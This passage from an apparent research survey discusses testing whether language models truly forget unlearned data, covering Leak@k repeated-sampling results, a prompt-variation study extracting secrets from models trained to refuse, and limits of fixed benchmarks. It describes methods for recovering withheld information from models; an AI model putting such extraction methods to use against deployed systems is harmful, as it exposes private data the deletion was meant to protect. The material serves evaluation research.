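Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, extended this work by measuring the most revealing of k answers. They drew 200 answers to each question and used them to estimate the score for smaller numbers of attempts. If c of n answers leak, a random selection of k contains at least one leak with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The table gives the average over TOFU questions for a Llama model with about one billion weights. The last two columns apply the formula for residual access, R, to these scores.

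| Model | Leak score, 1 answer | Leak score, 128 answers | R, 1 answer | R, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| NPO with less varied answers | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

After unlearning with NPO, the leak score rises from 0.21 for one answer to 0.75 for 128. The reference model never learned about these authors, yet its score also rises, from 0.17 to 0.62, so most of the increase comes from having more chances to guess. Residual access after NPO rises from 0.31 to 0.47, so repeated sampling exposes some extra knowledge, but far less than the raw scores suggest.

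One example question from MUSE was which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A reference model that had never seen the source article gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to guess, since a model that picks at random from four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

The fifth row of the table shows results for a remedy that Scholten and colleagues proposed, which trains the model to vary its answers less when asked about forgotten subjects. In this test, it leaked slightly more than ordinary NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. It almost eliminated leaks, but its score is far below the reference model's. That may suit a developer who wants no correct answers at all, but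 a model that had never learned the facts would behave differently.

Sampling settings also affect how many leaks a test finds. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable tokens, sampling another 127 answers hardly raised the leak score on TOFU. A tester whose settings differ from those of the released product could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much it leaks.

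Researchers disagree on whether repeated sampling counts as deliberate recovery. Qian and colleagues include it among their recovery methods, while Scholten and colleagues consider it a test of ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot to try again is sampling it twice without trying to extract a secret. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, repeated sampling brought back an average of 34% of the answers about news and 15% of those about the Harry Potter books. A more deliberate method that changed only the prompt brought back 51% and 31% of them, respectively.

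### Many answers or many prompts

A tester who gets fifty clean answers to an English question can't use them to estimate the rate of leaks in Hindi, because the calculation applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how easily a tester can miss leaks by trying too few prompts. They taught two Qwen3 models made-up 16-character secrets that a model could hardly guess, then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight versions of each of four features, such as the role the model should play and the form of the answer.

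Running all 4,096 prompts showed that 30 of 48 combinations of secret and trained model leaked at least once. A test of only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of those 30 cases. Most of the misses would have come from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts produced a leak. If only one prompt produces a leak, a tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

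Choosing prompts similar to those that had already leaked uncovered more of the leaking prompts, but it still missed about 43% of the leaking cases. This method can't guide the search until a first leak is found. The way the researchers ran the models also affected the results, since one secret leaked when they processed prompts in groups of eight but not one at a time.

These models had been trained to refuse, not to unlearn, so the 41% is not an estimate for unlearned models. But rare leaks are just as hard to find in unlearned models, and 4,096 prompts are very few compared with everything a user might type. Feng and Stiller also proved that, for models in general, certifying that no permitted prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. A leak is quick to confirm once found, but there is no known efficient way to prove that none exists. They found faster methods only for some restricted types of model.

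### Is a fixed benchmark enough?

A fixed benchmark takes few resources to run and lets researchers compare methods on the same questions. Lizzo and Heck consider the argument that a fixed set of questions may be a practical and sufficient standard when broader testing takes many resources. They reply that it supports only the claim that a model has succeeded on that benchmark. The broader claim that the information is inaccessible is false if even one route still recovers it.

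Some evidence supports using fixed benchmarks to compare unlearning methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the ranking of methods hardly changed with the number of answers sampled per question, and mostly matched the ranking under greedy decoding. A laboratory may therefore not need 128 answers to every question to find out which of two methods makes a model forget more.

The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the types of questions in the test. When Peleg and colleagues trained models on direct questions only, RMU leaked less than NPO on direct questions but more on reversed ones, so a benchmark of only direct questions would have ranked RMU above NPO.

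The amount of work involved is also an obstacle to broader testing. Language models can write a hundred thousand questions, but people still have to check translations, and Mazhar and Galhotra point out that testing the removal of even one item may take thousands of queries. A company that receives deletion requests every day could hardly test each deletion in 174 languages. It could still report which routes it had tested, as Lizzo and Heck recommend, and limit its claims to those.

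These studies all test research models. None examines the system cards in which AI developers describe their safety tests of new models, so the studies don't show whether companies test for unlearned knowledge in distant contexts before a release.
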